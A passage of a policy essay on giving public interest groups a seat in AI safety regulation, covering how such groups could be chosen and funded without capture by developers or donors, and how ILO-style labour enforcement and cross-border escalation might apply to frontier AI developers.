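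These priorities often compete for attention without contradicting each other. Amnesty International, for example, supported both the statement on warfare and the one on children. In March 2026, American unions, conservative family groups, Public Citizen and Pause AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its principles include keeping humans in charge of AI and avoiding monopolies, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

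Civil society groups can agree on principles more easily than on a deal. Suppose a developer offers to spend another $10 million on protecting children if the regulator drops a costly test for biological weapons. A children's charity and an AI safety group could both negotiate honestly and give opposite answers. Some groups also disagree about remedies. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation of present and future harms, but the group wants rules that do not undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A moratorium on all frontier models would also stop the most advanced open ones.

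One seat could work under a narrow law such as SB 53, which mainly concerns catastrophic risks, because groups that care most about children or warfare would have less at stake. The European code also covers fundamental rights, so it would need at least two seats. Each would be tied to particular duties, so that a children's charity, for example, could not trade away a weapons test.

### Whether a call for a moratorium is zealous

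The moratorium looks at first like a demand from what Ayres and Braithwaite call a zealous group, one that prefers fighting to cooperating, because it would apply to careful and careless developers alike. A company that met every condition it controlled would still have to stop until governments had done their part, so the demand gives it little reason to improve on its own.

The coalition answers that cooperation has already failed. In the statement published by Media Rights Agenda, the groups argue that companies return to rapid development after each warning and have fought binding regulation. They add that developers now accept the need to slow down, and that governments impose far stricter standards on medicines and aircraft than on AI. If this account is right, the groups are roughly following tit-for-tat.

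The demand for a moratorium is also less extreme than it sounds. It resembles the FDA's approval requirement for new drugs, which few people would call extreme. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Excluding everyone who wants a moratorium would therefore exclude a common opinion, whether or not a moratorium would be wise.

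A regulator should therefore judge a group by how it would use the seat. A union can campaign to ban asbestos and still negotiate sensibly over masks for workers who handle it today. Similarly, an organisation that wants a moratorium could help enforce a weaker law in the meantime. This would be hardest when a developer had done everything the law required to release a model. A representative of Pause AI might then lose supporters by accepting the release, but objecting would waste everyone's time.

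A two-year grant and a guaranteed seat might give a small campaign group more reason to protect its reputation for accuracy. Weak organisations neglect their future interests "since they may not have a future", as Joel Rogers puts it in an article that *Tripartism* quotes.

### Where the money comes from

Developers and their investors can easily outspend most of the groups that might oversee them. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Neither fund is likely to hold the third seat, but both can influence the politicians who would create it.

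Developers also fund organisations that could plausibly hold the third seat. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an AI training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers. The funding did not stop the union from endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* the following March. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Many were local community groups with no role in AI policy. But a charity that has received a grant may hesitate to join a later complaint against OpenAI, much as patient groups may hesitate to criticise the drug companies that fund them.

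These sums could grow much larger. If the foundation gave away just 1% of its roughly $130 billion stake in OpenAI each year, its annual grants would total $1.3 billion. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, most of which depends on the company's success. Even if every donor had good intentions, much of civil society could come to depend on the companies it is supposed to watch.

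AI safety organisations already rely on a few wealthy people, including investors in Anthropic. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

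None of this shows that donors dictate what groups say. The institute campaigns for much stricter rules than any developer wants, and its AI Safety Index criticises Anthropic as well as its rivals. But if ten safety groups depend on the same foundation, the checks they provide aren't independent of one another.

### Ways to choose the group

In Ayres and Braithwaite's basic model, either the state or a council of interested groups chooses who holds the seat. State selection is simple, but officials can favour groups that cause little trouble. Non-profits received only about a fifth of the places on the EU's Advisory Forum, and an American president could be more selective. Austin reports that Donald Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. A government with that view would be unlikely to appoint a group that wanted a slowdown. Elected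 officials may also hold grudges against groups that campaigned against them. In October 2026, the campaign group Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

A council of groups would be harder for the government to control. After the first UN dialogue on AI governance, five coalitions agreed on shared recommendations and published them in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). But a council that awards a valuable seat could keep out newcomers, and a foundation that funded most of the council's members could influence the vote.

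*Tripartism* also describes two more democratic methods. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers would have parties state in their election platforms which organisations they would give a role and what rules those organisations would have to follow. This would give every citizen an equal say in principle, but few people would choose a party for its views on AI watchdogs, and the winning party could reward its allies.

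The political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed vouchers instead. Every citizen would receive one and give it to an organisation, which would exchange it for public money. The state could then give the seat to the organisation with the most vouchers. Italy has a similar scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to a nonprofit. A cancer research charity usually receives the most, which suggests that vouchers favour famous organisations with popular causes.

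Advertising could also decide the result. Suppose a group needed two million vouchers to win and each cost $3 to attract through advertising. A developer could then put a friendly group in the seat for $6 million, less than a third of what Anthropic gave Public First Action.

### Ways to pay for it

*Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (Schwarcz, 2014) uses evidence from insurance regulation to examine publicly supported representation. Insurance has the usual imbalance between a few organised companies and many customers who each have little at stake. Companies can also control the outcome by supplying large amounts of information. Schwarcz distinguishes two remedies.

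The first is proxy advocacy, in which an independent government office represents the public before the regulator. American states used it widely in disputes over electricity and telephone prices in the 1970s and 1980s. Texas has such an office for insurance. The office can employ permanent experts and doesn't need donors, but the governor appoints its head and the legislature sets its budget, so a government that wanted lenient regulation could weaken both the regulator and the advocate.

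The second remedy, which Schwarcz calls tripartite, supports groups outside government. A law can require the regulator to consult a consumer panel, or it can provide reimbursement for groups that take part in the regulator's proceedings. Since 1988 California has let anyone challenge an insurer's proposed rates. A challenger who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision can recover reasonable costs from the insurer.

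Reimbursement rewards useful work, lets rivals challenge a complacent incumbent, and doesn't require anyone to choose a group in advance. However, groups have to spend the money first and may wait a long time to get it back. California's utilities commission runs a similar programme, and in 2013 the state auditor found that it often missed its 75-day deadline for deciding claims. Waiting a year for $200,000 may force a group with three employees to close, even if a group with $5 million in the bank can manage it. Experienced groups also learn how to win claims. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote California's insurance law, has received most of the money awarded under it.

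A bounty would attract more private enforcers. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. *Tripartism* reports that Congress's revival of these suits in the 1980s led to a surge in cases, mostly against defence contractors. Bounties suit frauds with a clear victim and a large sum to recover. A developer that skips a safety test may not have caused any financial loss yet, and bounty hunters would have little reason to spend months in negotiations.

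### A design that separates choosing from paying

| Method | Resists developers | Resists government | Resists a single donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State selection | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Council of groups | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Choice by political parties | Partly | No | Partly |
| Citizen vouchers | No | Mostly | No |
| Proxy advocate | Partly | No | Yes |
| Reimbursement | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

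Reimbursement does best overall, but it suits public hearings better than a continuing seat in confidential talks. For the seat itself, the safest approach would be to let randomly chosen citizens select the group and have a protected fund pay it:

1. To qualify, an organisation publishes its donors and accepts no money from developers, their foundations or their major shareholders. No other private donor can supply more than 20% of its income.
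2. Every two years, a jury of 100 citizens drawn by lot questions the qualified organisations and chooses one for each seat.
3. Developers pay a levy at a rate fixed by law. An independent fund gives each seat holder the same amount, whatever position it takes and however long a safety review lasts.
4. Organisations without a seat can still bring cases and recover their costs if a judge finds that they made a useful contribution. Small groups can receive part of the money in advance.

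Developers could not spend years courting the jurors, because nobody would know in advance who they were. The government could not dismiss a troublesome group before its term ended or cut its budget without changing the law. The donor rules would limit the influence of any one philanthropist, but they would also exclude many AI safety organisations unless they found new funders. These organisations employ many of the people best able to interpret a developer's test results. A union or consumer group that won the seat could hire these people as advisers, provided it told the regulator who else was paying them.

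The jury's weak point is the briefing, since 100 people with no background in AI would depend heavily on whoever explained it to them. Before creating a real seat, a government could test this by convening nine smaller juries to choose among the same organisations, with three briefed by the regulator, three by a panel of developers and three by a panel of civil society groups. If most juries chose the same organisation regardless of who briefed them, the method would be reasonably robust. If the juries briefed by developers consistently chose a different one, the law would have to let opposing sides brief every jury together.

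A second trial could test the organisations themselves. Researchers would write 20 fictional safety reports, half of them with serious faults, and put a developer's name on each at random. Each organisation seeking the seat would say which reports it would challenge. An organisation that challenged sound and faulty reports equally often would be either zealous or unable to tell them apart. If it challenged faulty reports less often when they carried the name of a company linked to its donors, it would have a bias that no disclosure form could reveal. The organisations would know they were being tested and might behave better than usual, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

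## Whether it could work across borders and under competition

Even a well-chosen and well-funded public interest group needs a state willing to impose sanctions. If the government protects its leading developers, or a developer can do the same work in another country, the group may win its case but change very little. Frontier developers have staff, customers and data centres in several countries, and the governments that could constrain them are also competing to lead in AI.

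### Fear of falling behind

Labour law has had a similar problem for over a century. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) describes it as a failure of collective action. Governments may prefer decent working conditions, but each fears losing trade and investment to countries with lower standards.

In AI, governments also worry about military power. Some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If they are right, a group's lawsuit that delayed an American model by 30 days would shorten the American lead by a third.

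China is unlikely to accept a similar delay. Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that no region of China has institutional checks on the Communist Party's authority over digital systems, and that formal rights last only until they conflict with party control. An organisation run by the party could hold civil society's seat, but it could not take a company the regulator favours to court against the party's wishes.

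This objection is weaker for rules about selling AI than for rules about developing it. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, so a European group that helped enforce it would slow American and Chinese models alike. Rules on training and internal use are harder to apply evenly, because a government can rarely inspect a laboratory abroad.

People who raise this objection also tend to attribute the cost of the safety rule itself to the third party. If the law already requires a test, a group that sues a developer for skipping it only makes that developer do what a compliant rival has already done. The third party adds costs through mistaken lawsuits and slower negotiations, and nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

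### Recruiting allies abroad

The best reply to the problem of an unwilling state is what Braithwaite calls networked escalation. Instead of moving to harsher penalties, a weak regulator or a civil society group recruits more allies, each with a power it lacks. For a union at a clothing factory in a country with a feeble labour ministry, it might work as follows:

1. The union asks the factory to correct the problem itself.
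2. If the factory refuses, the union publicises the abuse at home.
3. The union recruits a few allies, such as an international union confederation and the labour attaché at a foreign embassy.
4. If that fails, it recruits more. Campaigners can press the Western shops that buy the clothes, ethical funds can sell the parent company's shares, and lawyers can sue the parent company in a foreign court.
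5. Once the factory puts things right, the union and its allies ease off.

Much of the union's leverage comes from the threat of reaching the fourth step, because a factory that expects this has a reason to negotiate at the first. The factory can also recruit allies, such as an industry association or a friendly ministry, which gives the union a reason to keep its demands sensible.

Braithwaite notes that a poor country's health regulator can ask the American FDA to audit an unsafe drug trial. He also describes how villagers in Papua New Guinea, whose livelihoods depended on the polluted Fly River, used international law firms against the mining company BHP. A group's allies don't need to share its motives, so it can sometimes use the European Union's power against an American company, or American power against a European one.

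If a developer skipped a test promised in its safety framework and the federal government did not pursue the matter, an American civil society group could publish the evidence, send it to a European authority and complain to California's attorney general. It could also ask banks and hospitals to delay buying the model, and ask investors to question the company's directors. Even if the developer ignored the group, it might still worry about losing European sales.

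The method works only if the company wants something that an ally can withhold. Western brands could make Bangladeshi factories repair their buildings under the Accord because the factories needed orders. No customer has that power over a model that a developer uses only internally. A Chinese developer that sells abroad could lose foreign customers, but its employees could go to prison for giving evidence to a foreign group.

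Braithwaite admits that existing networks mostly favour rich countries and companies, and that only well-connected groups can escalate in this way. An AI safety group with contacts in Brussels and Sacramento might be able to escalate where a Kenyan group representing people harmed by the same model could not. Rod Rhodes, a colleague, also warned him that such networks can become closed clubs that exclude some interests.

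### An international body where unions vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the only intergovernmental body that gives employers and workers a vote alongside governments. Each of its 187 member states can send four voting delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against the government of the same country. A convention, the ILO's name for a treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

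The system works less well where the state controls the unions, because governments nominate all four delegates, although they are supposed to agree the worker delegate with the country's most representative unions. According to IndustriALL's *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), the committee that checks delegates' credentials faced questions about the legitimacy of the delegation from Belarus, where dozens of union leaders were in prison.

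The ILO's newest convention, which covers people who work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers, took about four years to agree. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* recounts that a meeting of experts in 2022 ended without conclusions. The ILO's Governing Body, in which employers and workers also vote, put the subject on the conference agenda in 2023 despite fierce employer opposition. The first round of negotiations, in June 2025, settled only about 15% of the text. Delegates finished the rest a year later and adopted the convention on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

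Under the convention, governments must require platforms to tell workers and their organisations how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. If an algorithm suspends a driver's account, the driver can ask for a written explanation and a review. Workers' delegates made substantial concessions to get these terms. The final text no longer gives workers' organisations a right to an explanation, and it replaces human review with a vaguer requirement for "appropriate human involvement". Employers also won looser wording on when a platform worker counts as an employee.

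A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* reports that the governments of China, Japan, Germany and France voted for the treaty. The United States voted against it, and its delegate objected to binding, prescriptive rules in fast-changing parts of the economy. Britain and India abstained.

Two months earlier, representatives of governments, employers and unions from 54 countries had agreed on the ILO's first conclusions about AI in manufacturing. According to the ILO, these recommend training, safe workplaces and negotiation between employers and workers over new technology, but they are only guidance.

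Both texts cover the use of AI at work, not the development of frontier models. A driver's right to an explanation does not stop a developer from skipping a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. The negotiations do show that unions can win binding language about algorithms from reluctant employers, but they took four years, and AI can change a lot in that time.

### From complaint to sanctions

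ILO member states must report regularly on the conventions they have ratified, and every three years on the fundamental ones. Twenty jurists review the reports and publish their criticisms. A committee of governments, employers and workers then discusses some of the cases at the International Labour Conference. In 2026 the committee examined 23 countries, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026).

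Unions don't have to wait for their government's report. Since 1951 they have been able to complain to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which deals with the rights to organise and bargain collectively. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, describes the procedure:

1. A national union or an international confederation files a complaint. It doesn't need the government's permission, and the government need not have ratified the relevant conventions.
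2. The committee asks the government to respond and can request documents.
3. The committee reports to the Governing Body and recommends a remedy if it finds a violation.

This procedure applies even to China. In a case about the arrest of Chinese labour activists, the committee asked for court records to check the government's claim that the arrests had nothing to do with labour protests, and China supplied some of them. A comparable committee for AI could hear a foreign group's complaint about a Chinese developer, but the Chinese government would still decide which documents to hand over.

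Giving three parties a say can also prolong disputes. Employers began openly contesting the right to strike in 1989, and in 2012 they argued that the ILO's main convention on unions gave no legal basis for it. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument by ten votes to four in May 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains that the court's opinion is not binding and does not define the scope of the right.

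If a government persistently ignores the ILO, the organisation's strongest response is Article 33 of its constitution. This lets the Governing Body recommend action to secure compliance, which can include sanctions, but member states have to carry it out. Menashe counts three uses of Article 33: against Myanmar over forced labour in 2000, against Belarus over union rights in 2023, and against Myanmar again in 2025 over both.

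The ILO's 2025 resolution on Myanmar resembles the upper steps of networked escalation. Fortify Rights (2025), a human rights group, says the resolution urges governments, companies and unions to make sure their dealings, including investments, supply chains and jet fuel sales, don't help the military regime. China, Russia, Belarus and Laos objected, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The junta called the resolution "politically motivated".

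A year later, IndustriALL reported that about 450,000 garment workers in Myanmar still earned less than $100 a month, in factories under martial law. It was still urging the EU to end Myanmar's trade preferences and urging clothing brands to leave. This is discouraging, but a military government fighting a civil war is an extreme case. A frontier developer that depends on foreign customers and investors would have much more to lose.

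Most enforcement of labour standards now happens outside the ILO, through trade agreements, buyers' codes of conduct and national courts. Menashe finds that these enforcers increasingly use the ILO's standards as their benchmark, which makes their demands more consistent. AI has no benchmark with comparable authority. If a European regulator, a Japanese bank and a Californian court each demanded different safety tests, a developer could reasonably complain that it did not know which to follow.

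### Whether ratification changes conduct

Promises alone seem to achieve little. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (Peksen and Blanton, 2017) used data from 1981 to 2011 and found that countries that had ratified core ILO conventions respected workers' rights less than those that had not. Ratification may let a government look respectable without changing anything. But governments with poor records may also have more reason to ratify, so this association doesn't prove that the conventions made conditions worse.

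Domestic politics seems to affect whether countries act on the treaties they ratify. The political scientist Jana von Stein, writing for Good Authority, describes a study of the convention on child labour that covered 139 countries over 30 years. Ratification was followed by significant reductions in child labour in democracies but by no meaningful reduction elsewhere. Democracies with a lot of child labour were also reluctant to ratify, perhaps because they expected their own citizens and courts to hold them to it. The governments most willing to sign an AI treaty could likewise be those that nobody at home can hold to it.

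Ma's study comes closest to testing the value of a third party. It covers 177 states from 1985 to 2012 and compares the jurists' reviews, which rely mainly on what governments report, with the complaints that unions and others bring to the committee. The reviews led to better laws but no detectable improvement in how officials and employers treated workers, while the complaints led to improvements in both. Ma's explanation is that unions can describe what happens in practice, while a government reporting on itself mostly describes its laws.

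This is encouraging for tripartism because the unions had no power to punish anyone. However, they did not choose their targets at random, and Ma's measure of labour rights draws partly on the ILO's own reports. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect changes in what the ILO wrote about rather than in how people behaved.

Competition can also spread standards. In *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014) studied ratifications from 1948 to 2009. According to Ma's summary, states were more likely to ratify when their economic partners had done so, since they then had less reason to fear losing exports or investment. If the United States and the EU adopted similar rules for frontier developers, Japan or South Korea might find it easier to follow, though it is less clear that a military rival would.

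### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

International forums on AI give civil society much less power than the ILO gives unions. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together 170 countries, industry and civil society. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, calls for a trust fund so that poorer governments and groups can take part. That would widen participation, but the dialogue cannot bind governments or hear complaints against developers.

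Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a more definite agreement. Its proposed Manchester Compact would call for human control of AI, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The independent checks might involve public interest groups, but a company could also claim to meet the requirement by hiring a testing firm. The G20 has usually let civil society and unions send recommendations through official channels, but has not given them a vote.

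| | ILO | UN dialogue | Manchester Compact (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, employers and workers vote | Nobody; it discusses and publishes a summary | G20 governments |
| Role of outside groups | Unions and employers hold half the votes | They take part in discussions | No formal role announced |
| Complaints | Unions and employers can complain about governments | None | None announced |
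| Strongest response to a violation | Recommending sanctions to member states | None | None announced |

The compact will be difficult to agree. The Paris Call went ahead without the United States and China, but a G20 agreement would normally need both. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that President Trump rejected global AI rules of the kind Britain wanted. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, a British group could have no treaty to cite or statute to enforce.

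The compact could copy the ILO's complaints procedure more easily than its voting system. Governments could let recognised groups from any country submit evidence that a developer had hidden an incident, and require the developer's home government to answer in public. This would not require a new court, and Ma's results suggest it might improve conduct as well as laws.

### What would settle the question

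To learn whether a third party causes developers to move work elsewhere, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of the safety rules it enforces. Suppose two neighbouring American states required developers to run the same tests on models trained there, but only one let public interest groups sue over a skipped test. Researchers could compare where developers placed new training runs in the two years before the laws and the three years after, allowing for differences in electricity prices and tax breaks.

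If developers moved their training to the state that doesn't grant the right to sue, that right would probably be the reason. If they stayed, they would be even less likely to leave the country over it, since moving abroad costs more than moving to a neighbouring state. Because there are so few developers, only a large shift would be convincing evidence that the right drove them away.

A country could also lose its lead without any company moving, if lawsuits slowed its developers while foreign rivals caught up. A regulator could check this by recording how many days each group's intervention delayed a model and whether a judge upheld the objection. If the nearest foreign rival was 90 days behind, competition would be a poor reason to exclude groups that typically added three days, but a good reason to exclude them if they added 40 days and most of their objections failed. If the delays were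 long but judges upheld most of the objections, the problem would be that developers had been keeping their lead by breaking the law.
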